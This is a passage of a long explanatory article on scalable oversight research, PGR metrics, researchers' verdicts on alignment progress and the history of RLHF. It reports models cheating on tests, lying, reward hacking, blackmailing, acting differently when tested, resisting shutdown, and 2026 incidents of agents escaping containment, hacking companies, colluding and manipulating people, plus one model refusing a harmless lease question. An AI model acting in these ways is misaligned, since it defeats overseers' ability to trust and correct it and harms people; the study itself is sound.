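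Overseers' own performance also changes. In Jain and colleagues' study, unassisted raters' scores on the same sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% through practice alone, a larger gain than any of the AI assistance produced. Anyone comparing results from two different years without knowing about this effect would have credited the improvement to the AI tools.

PGR looks more comparable because it always runs from zero to one, but the two ends mean something different in each study.

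| Study | Task | PGR of zero | PGR of one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Language tests | GPT-2-level teacher | GPT-4 trained on correct labels | 25%, or nearly 80% with the extra term |
| Burns and colleagues | ChatGPT preferences | Weaker model as teacher | Stronger model trained on human preferences | About 10% |
| Wen and colleagues | Chat preferences | Qwen teacher, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen student, 4 billion, trained on correct labels | 23% by people, 97% by agents |
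| Kenton and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Model trained on AI feedback alone | Model trained on known answers | 45% with debate |

In the last row, zero is the performance the strong model reached by learning from the weak judge without a critic, rather than the weak judge's own accuracy. This baseline is much higher, so the numbers don't show whether 45% there is a greater or smaller achievement than 80% on the language tests.

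PGR can even fall while oversight improves. If the teacher in the invented example above were right 80% of the time and the student reached 84%, the student would make fewer mistakes than before, but its PGR would drop from 70% to 40%. PGR can be compared safely only between methods tested on the same models and data, so the rise from 23% to 97% is evidence of improvement, but a rise from 10% in 2023 to 97% in 2026 would not be.

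### What PGR leaves out about superhuman models

A high PGR shows that a method can draw out what a strong model already knows when its teacher is often wrong, which is a real part of the oversight problem. It doesn't show that the answers are reliable, because the ceiling may be low. If the teacher is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, a student with a PGR of 97% is still wrong about one time in nine.

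Burns and colleagues gave two reasons to expect worse results when humans supervise superhuman models. First, a large model's training data contains very little text by small models but an enormous amount by people, so it might imitate human mistakes much more easily than a small model's. Second, their strong models had learned from text by people who could do the tasks. A model trained on every published criticism of quantitative easing can recognise a good one even if its teacher can't. But if a model understood the economy better than any economist, that understanding would not be in its training data, and a few thousand labels from confused humans might not bring it out.

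These experiments also trained students on a fixed set of labels. Developers would want to use the trained student as a reward model, and another model trained against it for a long time would be rewarded for exploiting its mistakes. Burns and colleagues left testing students under this pressure to future work. A student that scores well on ordinary examples could still fail, as DeepMind's judge did when a model was trained against it without a critic.

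Nobody could calculate the PGR for a superhuman model, because the formula needs a ceiling that comes from training on correct answers. Researchers can get closer to that case by testing methods on questions whose answers emerge later or that only a few specialists can settle, but these tests still require somebody to eventually know the answers. The hard fuzzy tasks on which Leike reported little progress in 2025 are difficult to score even now, when people can still read the models' work.

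## How do the agenda's founders and critics judge its results?

Nobody can measure how well superhuman models are overseen, so any overall verdict on the agenda is a matter of judgment. Between November 2025 and November 2026, several of the people who know the agenda best gave their verdicts. None of them thinks it has produced a method that will reliably supervise systems far more capable than people. Jan Leike is the most hopeful, mainly because he thinks people may never have to supervise such systems themselves. Geoffrey Irving thinks the AI companies' methods could work but knows of no strong argument that they will, and Paul Christiano doesn't think any single approach is more likely than not to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic, thinks no existing institution can solve the problem.

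Most of these founders and critics have something at stake. Leike works for Anthropic, which sells the models he is judging. Irving's new organisation raises money on the premise that the companies' research is not enough. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gave his views as a private citizen.

### Leike's case for optimism

In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike wrote that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He had been much more nervous earlier in 2025, when companies had begun to use far more reinforcement learning and the early results were worrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Leike now says that a memo he wrote to colleagues about this did not age well. Companies kept increasing this kind of training, but the models' behaviour improved.

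His main evidence comes from automated auditing. Researchers give one model a scenario, and that model tries to get the model being tested to misbehave. Another model then grades the transcript. In one scenario, for example, the tested model can avoid an imminent shutdown only by letting people come to harm. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved a lot better than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier. Opus 4.5 did better still in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5.

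A model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests, and removed that data. The finished model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less, which is fair evidence that the improvement was real. But an audit can only find misbehaviour that one model provokes and another identifies, and *Alignment is not solved* describes the method as very imperfect.

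Leike thinks most of this progress came from simple measures, such as training on examples of good behaviour, and little of it from scalable oversight. These measures depend on people being able to read what a model writes. When people no longer can, he expects developers to be trying to raise a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He calls this the hard part of alignment and says it is still unsolved, citing his team's lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks.

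Under Leike's plan, people only need to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it. That model can then work out how to align its more capable successors. Alignment researchers could check its work because it would be in their own field. Leike thinks such a model is near. During 2025, Claude came to write almost all of his colleagues' research code and do most of their transcript reading. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

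Alignment research is itself a hard, fuzzy task, so the plan seems to require what Leike's team could not do. Leike replies that much of the research has measurable goals, such as performance gap recovered (PGR) for weak-to-strong generalisation or audit scores for finished models. He says his team spends little time deciding what is worth studying, and that if models are bad at this, they could compensate by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

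A reader's comment under the post raises a serious objection to this. Science corrects its errors because different groups make different mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. Ten copies of a model with the same blind spot could all miss it 30% of the time, and repeating the experiment wouldn't help if every copy misread the result the same way. The reader adds that routine work is full of small judgments, such as which results to plot or which oddities to mention, so nobody can separate out the fuzzy parts and check only those. The unexpected cheating by Anthropic's automated researchers supports the objection, because their goal was a high PGR, one of the measures Leike relies on.

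### An easy stretch before the hard part

Two months earlier, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, drew a less hopeful conclusion from much the same evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned. He would probably choose the values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person, if both were thought through as fully as possible.

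But Hubinger doesn't think models have yet posed the difficulties that first made people worry. His colleague Chris Olah ranks how hard alignment might be on a scale from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, a famously difficult problem in computer science. Hubinger puts faults such as reward hacking and blackmail at the easy end, because people can see them, change the training and check again. Alignment as a whole could still be as hard as Apollo, and he thinks success with the visible faults is little evidence against that.

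He says the same about oversight. The record of a model's work can be so long that researchers want AI help to read it, but a person could understand everything in it. If he is right, the AI graders and summaries that developers now use have saved people a lot of work but have not yet been tested on the problem that scalable oversight was meant to solve.

Hubinger also worries that a model could behave well where people can check it and badly where they can't. In early 2024 he had estimated the chance of a catastrophe from each of three causes:

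| Possible cause | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a bad character that the model picked up from text | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world selects for power-seeking | 20–25% | Hardly tested yet, and still the greatest worry |

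The bad characters seen so far are often melodramatic, like the AIs in fiction, and write down their plans. Hubinger expects more capable models to draw on their own idea of how a real superintelligence would behave, and a malign character of that kind would be much better at hiding its aims. He worries more about training on long tasks, such as running a business at a profit for years, because it rewards a model for gathering money and influence. If the model comes to want these things for its own ends, it has a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes it.

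He supports Leike's plan to automate alignment research but gives several reasons not to depend on it. People will probably still be doing much of the research when the hard problems arrive. Someone has to align the automated researcher first, and that might require solving some of the hard problems. People who haven't worked on these problems will be poor judges of an AI's work on them. If companies are racing, there may also be too little time left at the end.

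Leike, a colleague of Hubinger's, discussed the post with him before it was published, and the two agree on most of the facts. They disagree about how much to conclude from a year of good results with models that people can still understand.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Irving has been having a version of this argument since 2018 or 2019, when his opponent was Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the original papers on debate and amplification and now runs Anthropic. Irving told 80,000 Hours in mid-2026 that they used to sketch their positions on a blackboard at OpenAI. Amodei thought that if you trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scaled it up, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving expected some sort of abrupt change between human ability and superintelligence, and all the available data come from before that change.

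Part of Irving's distrust comes from training models. In about 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that mostly answered factual questions and had become fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. The team then also trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions politely, but it readily wrote viciously racist poems. When the interviewer suggested that a far more capable model would not make that mistake, Irving replied that Claude Fable had recently refused to help him with a question about his rental contract, apparently because it treated the question as a possible cyberattack.

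These anecdotes are weak evidence about superintelligence, because Sparrow was much less capable than current models and refusing to discuss a lease isn't dangerous. They still show that behaviour learned in one setting can fail in another, and that larger models have this problem to some extent. Irving accepts that generalisation probably improves as models do, but he objects to how heavily the companies are relying on it.

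Irving also sees some evidence on the other side. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it began to praise dictators, and OpenAI has reported that training on good behaviour can spread in a similar way. Models seem to pick up traits in bundles from the people whose writing they learn from. Irving's main hope is that if developers understood these bundles well enough to keep the good ones intact during heavy training, good behaviour might survive the change he expects. A model that starts out good enough would then help supervise its own training and become a little better each round. If it starts out slightly worse, its faults might compound instead. He says a perfectly good superintelligence could safely supervise the training of all its predecessors, but developers have to start with the weaker models.

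He is less confident that people could correct mistakes along the way. When the developers of AlphaGo trained it badly, it looked superhuman against copies of itself and then lost heavily to a person, so they adjusted the training and tried again. Mistakes that make a model less capable show up because the model is not much use. A mistake in alignment might show up only when the model takes control. Irving supposes, for illustration, that at the level of superintelligence each kind of failure has a 20% chance with every new model. Over five models, the failures of capability would cost the developers about one generation of progress. The chance of getting through all five without a takeover would be

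0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The 20% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes the five models are independent, but the contrast between the two kinds of failure holds whatever the percentage.

Rohin Shah of DeepMind has argued, more optimistically, that models won't learn to take over the world because developers will mostly train them on tasks that take a week, or a month at most, and taking over the world isn't a useful strategy in so short a time. Irving thinks this is completely wrong, because a model could write a plan lasting several years in a week and then carry it out in pieces that each take less than a week. This is a good argument that such a model would be able to seize power, but it doesn't explain why training on short tasks would make the model want to. Hubinger worries most about long tasks because he thinks training on them could make a model want to seize power.

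### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, debated Irving for 90 minutes in August 2026 at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. They began by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, while the listener raised or lowered his hand to show how strongly he disagreed. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened with the claim that aligning a superintelligence is more or less beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving held his hand high in response.

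Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make the fuller case in *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote. They argue that AI progress will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones. If anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, they argue, the expected outcome is human extinction. They also point out that AI spends little time at the level of the best people. For example, in about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

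If alignment research goes the way Go did, Leike's plan is in trouble. It needs a period in which AI does the research as well as people do and people can still follow the work, and that period could be very short. Go is only a loose comparison, though, because a Go program can play millions of games and learn from every result. Much alignment research has no such score, which might slow AI's progress in the field. Irving expects skills on fuzzy tasks to lag behind skills on checkable ones, but he doubts the lag will last for years. He also told 80,000 Hours that there seemed to be too little data on how good models are at fuzzy tasks, and that he knew of no website that tracks it, so it is hard to tell how long the lag will last.

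Irving's reasons for thinking the problem tractable are close to his reasons for inventing debate. He likes the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who wrote bills containing obscure clauses that gave him more power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. Irving says a second Moses working against the first would have pointed them out. The example may be too favorable to debate, because neither side can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

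Irving and Yudkowsky are closer on policy than the raised hand suggests. Bensinger and colleagues call for governments to intervene aggressively. Asked when to slow AI development, Irving said "now", and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right time in the past. He thinks agreement among fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown. One of his reasons for slowing down is that the training methods that work for alignment may turn out to be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, and companies in an all-out race would not accept that. Leike and colleagues had hoped in 2018 that safe training would have no such drawback.

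### How long does oversight have to last?

In 2018 Leike and colleagues regarded any method that would fail on broadly superhuman systems as a stopgap. Several researchers now think that a stopgap is the right thing to aim for. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that debate or amplification would keep working on arbitrarily powerful models, and for that reason he dislikes the name "scalable oversight". But he is reasonably optimistic that such methods can help people oversee models that are about as capable as people in general, or somewhat more so. He would most like to see three kinds of work:

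- tests in which models actively try to subvert the people or systems overseeing them;
- better results on questions that are hard to check, such as those in philosophy, strategy and alignment research itself;
- ways to detect reward hacking by models capable enough to fool an unaided person.

Another researcher who replied to Greenblatt shared his doubts about methods that build up from a weak overseer to stronger ones. But this researcher thought that methods that draw out the strong model's own knowledge might keep working for much longer, and that debate might too, given substantial new ideas.

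Recent experiments look more successful by Greenblatt's standard than by the founders' original one. DeepMind's debate training, for example, kept a moderately weaker judge useful for longer, and a developer would not need it to work forever. But hardly any of the experiments tested the overseer against a model with a strong incentive to defeat it.

Christiano's view is similar, but he thinks there may be less time. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers continued without burdensome precautions. In Patel's summary, Christiano expects fixes for reward hacking and better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He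 does not think any current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving one another.

A few model generations may not take long. Anthropic released new models in May, September and November 2025. Christiano and Leike are counting on much the same thing, but Leike writes as though a careful team could succeed through steady improvement. Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their models from being stolen. Otherwise, he argues, a developer that saw its models going wrong could not risk slowing down.

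Even if each approach has less than even odds of success, trying several could give better odds. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of success and failed independently, the chance that at least one would work would be 78%. If all three would fail for the same reason, such as the abrupt change that Irving expects, the chance would stay at 40%.

The plan to automate alignment research also looks circular. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), by Irving and his colleagues, argues that developers would have to train the research agents to do fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks reliably. The leading ways to do that are generalisation and scalable oversight. So oversight has to work on fuzzy tasks before AI can take over the research that is supposed to make up for oversight's limits. Leike's list of measurable goals is a reasonable answer for much of the daily work, but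 a weaker one for the initial decision to trust a model with the research, which has no score and on which all the later work depends.

### What would count as evidence?

Leike draws his evidence from the newest models because they are the closest available to future models. Irving thinks even these models come before the change that matters, and he suggests two other ways to study what happens after it. Researchers can design small experiments that reproduce an obstacle they expect superintelligence to bring, or they can build a mathematical model of the situation and see which oversight methods work in it.

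He co-founded a nonprofit, Resolution, to do both. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, with researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, where Irving had been chief scientist, and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, the founders want principled reasons to expect that it will behave well. They describe most of the companies' work as reactive and say it produces methods that function but give little idea of when they will fail.

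Among other things, they hope to find an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that, with enough training and data, a method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Such proofs exist for some simple reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to produce one for them. Instead it plans to prove results under stated assumptions about training, then run experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions. In debate, for example, the experiments are needed because the best strategies could be perfectly safe but are no use if training never reaches them. Training did not reach the best strategies in Guan and Hou's small experiment.

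The founders are pursuing several fields at once, including scalable oversight, game theory and the study of models' characters, and say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. They also plan to automate much of the work. Proofs suit automation because a computer can check them, so AI can search for them without a human grader. But someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving, and the founders are not confident that automation will arrive in time. They also concede that their theorems will be about toy versions of the problem.

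By August, Resolution had a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on its hiring and computing needs. It intends to publish obstacles as readily as successes. The founders gave this as a reason to stay outside the AI companies, because they "might need to yell" if they find only obstacles.

Irving thinks the existing experiments have been poor at finding obstacles. He wrote in an online discussion that most follow-up studies of debate and other oversight methods were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. If he is right, the successful debates of recent years are not evidence that the problem is rare. He wants more experiments with people, and question sets chosen to expose the problem.

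Hubinger prefers another kind of evidence. He wants researchers to build models with deliberate faults and test whether their methods find and remove them, because the researchers already know what faults they planted. He also wants more use of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A more capable model may get better at acting well during a test, but he sees no similar reason for it to get better at not thinking about the test. Both proposals fill a gap in Leike's evidence. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops naturally, just as Resolution's theorems may leave out whatever matters most about real training.

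Even the evidence from current models supports more than one reading. Leike is encouraged that a few simple measures almost eliminated blackmail, while Irving is discouraged that companies have tried hard to get rid of reward hacking and still release models that do it. Both are right about the facts, but Irving's example is more relevant to oversight, because reward hacking happens when a grader can't tell good work from work that only looks good.

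### Later in 2026

In a post marking a year since the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list several serious incidents from the months after Leike's post. AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and hacked other companies in July. Groups of them worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. According to Yudkowsky and his co-authors, OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and in August the situation turned out to have been much worse than its first announcements implied.

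This is consistent with what Leike wrote in January, since he was describing the models of 2025 and warned that AI might start to improve too quickly for researchers to keep up. But he also expected the transition to be "pretty continuous", so that developers could improve their safeguards along with their models. By the summer, OpenAI's safeguards were failing to contain its agents, which suggests that the safeguards had already fallen behind the models.

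The incidents are not clear failures of oversight in the strict sense, because people don't need a method such as debate to see that an agent has done wrong when it breaks out of a test and attacks another company. Hubinger had put such visible faults at the easy end of the scale, where people can notice a problem and train it away. In 2026 the companies had difficulty preventing these faults even after people noticed them, which suggests that such problems are harder to fix than either he or Leike had supposed.

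Irving had disputed Amodei's faith in generalisation at the blackboard, and by early December Amodei was arguing for a slower pace of AI development. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the second of Amodei's essays on pacing the development of frontier models, which sets out five things that AI legislation should include and some steps that Anthropic has taken on its own. Amodei may still hold the same view of generalisation, since someone who expects good behaviour to carry over can also want more time to check.

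## Would the useful methods have come without the agenda?

RLHF made language models much easier to use, and the people who developed it were largely the people who proposed scalable oversight. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues that they set out to make powerful AI safe and ended up hastening its arrival. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, had argued three years before Ngo that someone would have developed RLHF anyway and that safety research needed it. Judging between them depends on who invented RLHF, how much sooner it came because of these researchers, and whether it did more good than harm. The evidence is good on the first question, patchy on the second and very limited on the third.

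### Ngo's charge

Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, treats scalable oversight as a halfway stage between trying to solve alignment and simply building better AI. He writes that whatever theoretical merits amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling had were "immediately decoupled" from the engineering their authors did, which was RLHF. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about making AI more capable would have done much the same work. For example, Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, but the papers on language models added reinforcement learning because it improved the models' performance.

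Ngo traces the line from there to ChatGPT:

1. Christiano, Leike, Irving and Amodei worked on RLHF, first for simple simulated tasks and then for language models.
2. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT.
3. John Schulman, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", worked on WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him.
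4. ChatGPT took over techniques from InstructGPT and, as Ngo understands it, much of WebGPT's code. Someone who was on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Ngo finds the same pattern elsewhere. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led the work on Sparrow. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected reinforcement learning to be too simple to work on Sparrow, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper proposed to study alignment on a general-purpose assistant, which its researchers first had to build. RLHF was supposed to lead to something better, but Ngo thinks the next step more or less never came, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to AI.

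The sequence of events is mostly right, but "immediately" is unfair. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls planning to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and a first version of amplification by the end of that year. Both plans were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. The amplification work did happen, as the project on summarising novels, and Irving, Barnes and Christiano held their debates in the same years. The two lines of work were connected, but RLHF, which produced better products, grew much faster.

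### Who invented it

Researchers with no stake in scalable oversight were already training language systems on human feedback. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues list groups outside OpenAI that had used such feedback as a reward for dialogue, translation, story writing and several other language tasks, mostly between 2016 and 2019.

None of them turned it into a general assistant, though. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano published his defence, made this point in the comments. He said that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, excluding Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman liked reinforcement learning and would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka countered that Schulman also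 cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had made the case against it. Christiano doubted that, since Schulman wanted to make useful things.

The lack of independent teams is weaker evidence than it looks, because once OpenAI had published a working method, nobody else had any reason to invent it. But Christiano's own account makes it harder to believe that others were about to invent it. He says that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, and that he worked on RLHF partly to change their minds. If he did change their minds, he deserves more credit for the method, and bears more responsibility for what followed, than if it would have come anyway.

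The methods that came after RLHF probably depended less on the agenda than RLHF did. Christiano says his team had already discussed having a model predict people's judgments instead of collecting new ones. This is close to AI feedback, and it becomes obvious to try once models are good enough. Verifiable rewards come more from programs like AlphaGo Zero than from the agenda.

### What RLHF added to supervised training

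Ngo's main evidence that RLHF mattered is that raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. He mistakenly adds in brackets that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning, which here means training to imitate answers that people had written. The larger model was ordinary GPT-3. The smaller one had been through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much reinforcement learning added.

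Ouyang and colleagues also made a more useful comparison, between models of the same size. Each row shows how often raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to another version of GPT-3 of that size.

| Compared with | Raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a good prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised training on people's answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after training on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
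| GPT-3 after training on T0, another such collection | 79% |

The third row comes closest to measuring what reinforcement learning added. The improvement is clear, but raters still preferred the supervised model's answer about one time in four. Prompting also did surprisingly well. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put in front of GPT-3's instructions, and the better attempt made up a good part of the difference. The percentages in the table don't rank the weaker models reliably, however, and when the researchers compared them all with a single baseline, supervised training beat prompting. OpenAI had also been offering customers earlier InstructGPT models trained only on written examples, so supervised training was enough for a product that people would use.

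Beth Barnes also objected that OpenAI had probably trained InstructGPT to suit the particular people who then rated it. Ngo first said this didn't change his point much, then conceded that it could bring the hundredfold advantage in size "a long way down". He may have conceded too much, because Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first did. The second group came from the same agencies, so they may have had similar tastes, but the model had not simply learned the quirks of 40 people.

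### What it added to ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then. Habryka attributed most of this success to RLHF, because he saw no other substantial difference from GPT-3. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users rather than to serve developers, that it had made the chatbot easy to try, and that most people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought a model trained by supervised learning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

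A comparison of two models that OpenAI released in 2022 comes close to testing this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning and text-davinci-003 by RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was modestly better. Other commenters pointed out that this isn't a clean test. OpenAI may have used different underlying data for the two models. More importantly, text-davinci-002 had learned from the answers of its predecessors that people rated highest, so human feedback had already shaped it. The comparison is therefore about reinforcement learning with a reward model, and can't show how a model would have done without human ratings. We also can't know whether text-davinci-003 would have attracted much attention on its own, because ChatGPT followed within days.

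Habryka, and later Ngo, also pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023, which called itself Sydney and was sometimes hostile to users. Habryka took it as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was a guess by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Another commenter noticed that Sydney often repeated itself, unlike text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which had not been through RLHF, so Microsoft may just have trained Sydney badly.

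One participant suggested that supervised training is nearly as good as RLHF at producing good answers, but that RLHF is better at preventing bad ones. Nobody in the discussion tested this, but it would explain why the two sides judge the same products so differently. A benchmark averages over ordinary questions, while a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about the worst thing it might say.

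### How much sooner?

Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate how much later powerful AI would arrive without ChatGPT. Habryka guessed ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, out of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5%, and thought it might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka's estimate was several times higher because he thought the extra money went more directly into the most advanced systems than most AI investment does, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

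| Who estimated it | What they imagined removing | How much sooner AI came because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| A commenter on Ngo's post | Everything the AI safety community did to speed up AI | At most 2–4 years |

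Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make RLHF's share of the speedup at least four to eight weeks. All of these estimates are guesses, and they differ mainly because people imagine removing different things from history. If one researcher's work is removed, others could still have done it, but removing a whole community also removes many of those others. So Christiano can be right that his own work sped up AI by only days, even if his community sped it up by years.

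Christiano thinks the best argument that safety researchers did harm is that they helped train language models, and that RLHF is the weaker case. Ngo's history supports him. Dario Amodei led the effort to scale up GPT-3 and argued that safety research needed models capable of a real conversation about human values. Irving recalled that the team had struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". According to Ngo, Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI, while Irving supported it and later helped persuade DeepMind to take language models seriously. The wish to study oversight became a reason to build bigger models, and building them probably sped up AI more than any training method did. But it was far from the only reason. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, without alignment in mind,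 and Alec Radford's first GPT was also unrelated to alignment.

### Was the effect good?

Christiano gives several reasons why oversight research needed RLHF first. Debate and recursive reward modelling build directly on RLHF, because they also involve learning a reward from an expensive judge. Researchers can learn how RLHF fails by running it, instead of arguing about how it might fail. And it's hard to interest anyone in fixing a subtle flaw in a method that nobody has yet made work.

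Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, added a scientific reason in a reply to Ngo. If researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, and the model had improved, they could not have told whether the improvement came from the debate or just from the human ratings. DeepMind's 2026 experiment illustrates his point, because its result depends on a comparison with the same model trained without a critic.

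These are good arguments for doing RLHF before debate, but less convincing ones for doing it as early as 2017. Christiano says he made a big miscalculation when he expected debate and decomposition to start giving interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He finds this the most compelling argument against the value of the work, since researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied whatever worked on small models.

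Someone also told Christiano that his defence undercut itself, because if RLHF would have come anyway, the work did neither harm nor good. He answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. That's true, but it has to apply to harms as well as benefits. He can fairly say that in 2017 the method was useful to researchers and worth little to companies, so an early start gave safety research years and the industry only days. The benefit then depends on what researchers did with those years. They learned a good deal about how models exploit reward models, but they didn't get far with amplification or debate until much later.

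Christiano also argued that speeding up AI might be safer. If people avoid making models useful, they underestimate them for longer, then spend a great deal of money at once when they notice, which makes progress more abrupt. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. Ngo distrusts the argument because anyone can use it to justify their own work. People who speed up algorithms assume that a shortage of chips will limit progress later, and people who speed up investment assume that something else will. He adds that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility of AI improving its own software very quickly without more chips, in which case earlier progress in software only brought that moment closer.

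A commenter named Lukas defended the overhang argument, writing that it was always about how fast things move once powerful AI is close, not about when it arrives. He added that even AI that improves its own software would do so more slowly with fewer chips. This correction is fair in principle, but it depends on the supply of chips staying much the same, and the success of ChatGPT is one reason companies bought so many more of them. Even Marks, who defends RLHF on other grounds, thinks the arguments about overhangs look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

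Ngo thinks nobody can reliably work out what would have happened if AI hadn't been sped up, and he doesn't claim to know that speeding it up was bad on balance. He thinks this uncertainty made it easy for researchers to justify prestigious, well-paid work they wanted to do anyway. He complains that Christiano's defence left out the InstructGPT results and originally didn't mention ChatGPT, which had come out two months earlier. Lukas objected that Ngo can't show the reasoning was bad without showing that the harms exceeded the benefits, which is the calculation Ngo says nobody can do. That objection seems right for RLHF. The omissions are a reason to check Christiano's estimates, but they don't show that he was wrong, and the InstructGPT results fit his view better than Ngo thought.

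In the discussion, a reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI, had praised its follow-up paper on summarising text because the researchers had expected their reward model to break down under heavy optimisation and had measured when it did. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF "was a reasonable bet at the time, and just looks bad in hindsight". But Ngo still objected when Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in September, saying that ties to the company had led safety researchers, himself and Christiano included, to act with too little integrity. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, said he was joining to help with safety oversight. He also warned that training agents by reinforcement learning to maximise reward may lead them to undermine human control.

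Ngo expects the same thing to happen with scalable oversight itself. Companies want AI to get better at fuzzy tasks, so they need better ways to grade its work on them. He predicts that oversight research will be good enough to supply training data for current models but not to supervise much more capable ones. Marks's experience partly supports this. He publishes less of his work than he used to. One reason he gives is that some of it makes models more commercially valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who don't want to help competitors.

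## Could the successes and failures have been predicted?

Researchers predicted the direction of AI better than its timing, and some of the obstacles better than the methods developers would adopt. By early 2019 Geoffrey Irving expected language models trained by reinforcement learning to lead all the way to general AI, but he expected reasoning models sooner than they came. RLHF worked much better than Jan Leike had expected. In 2023 he thought scalable oversight would contribute much to aligning AI systems that do research, but simpler measures seem to have contributed more so far.

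### The forecasts

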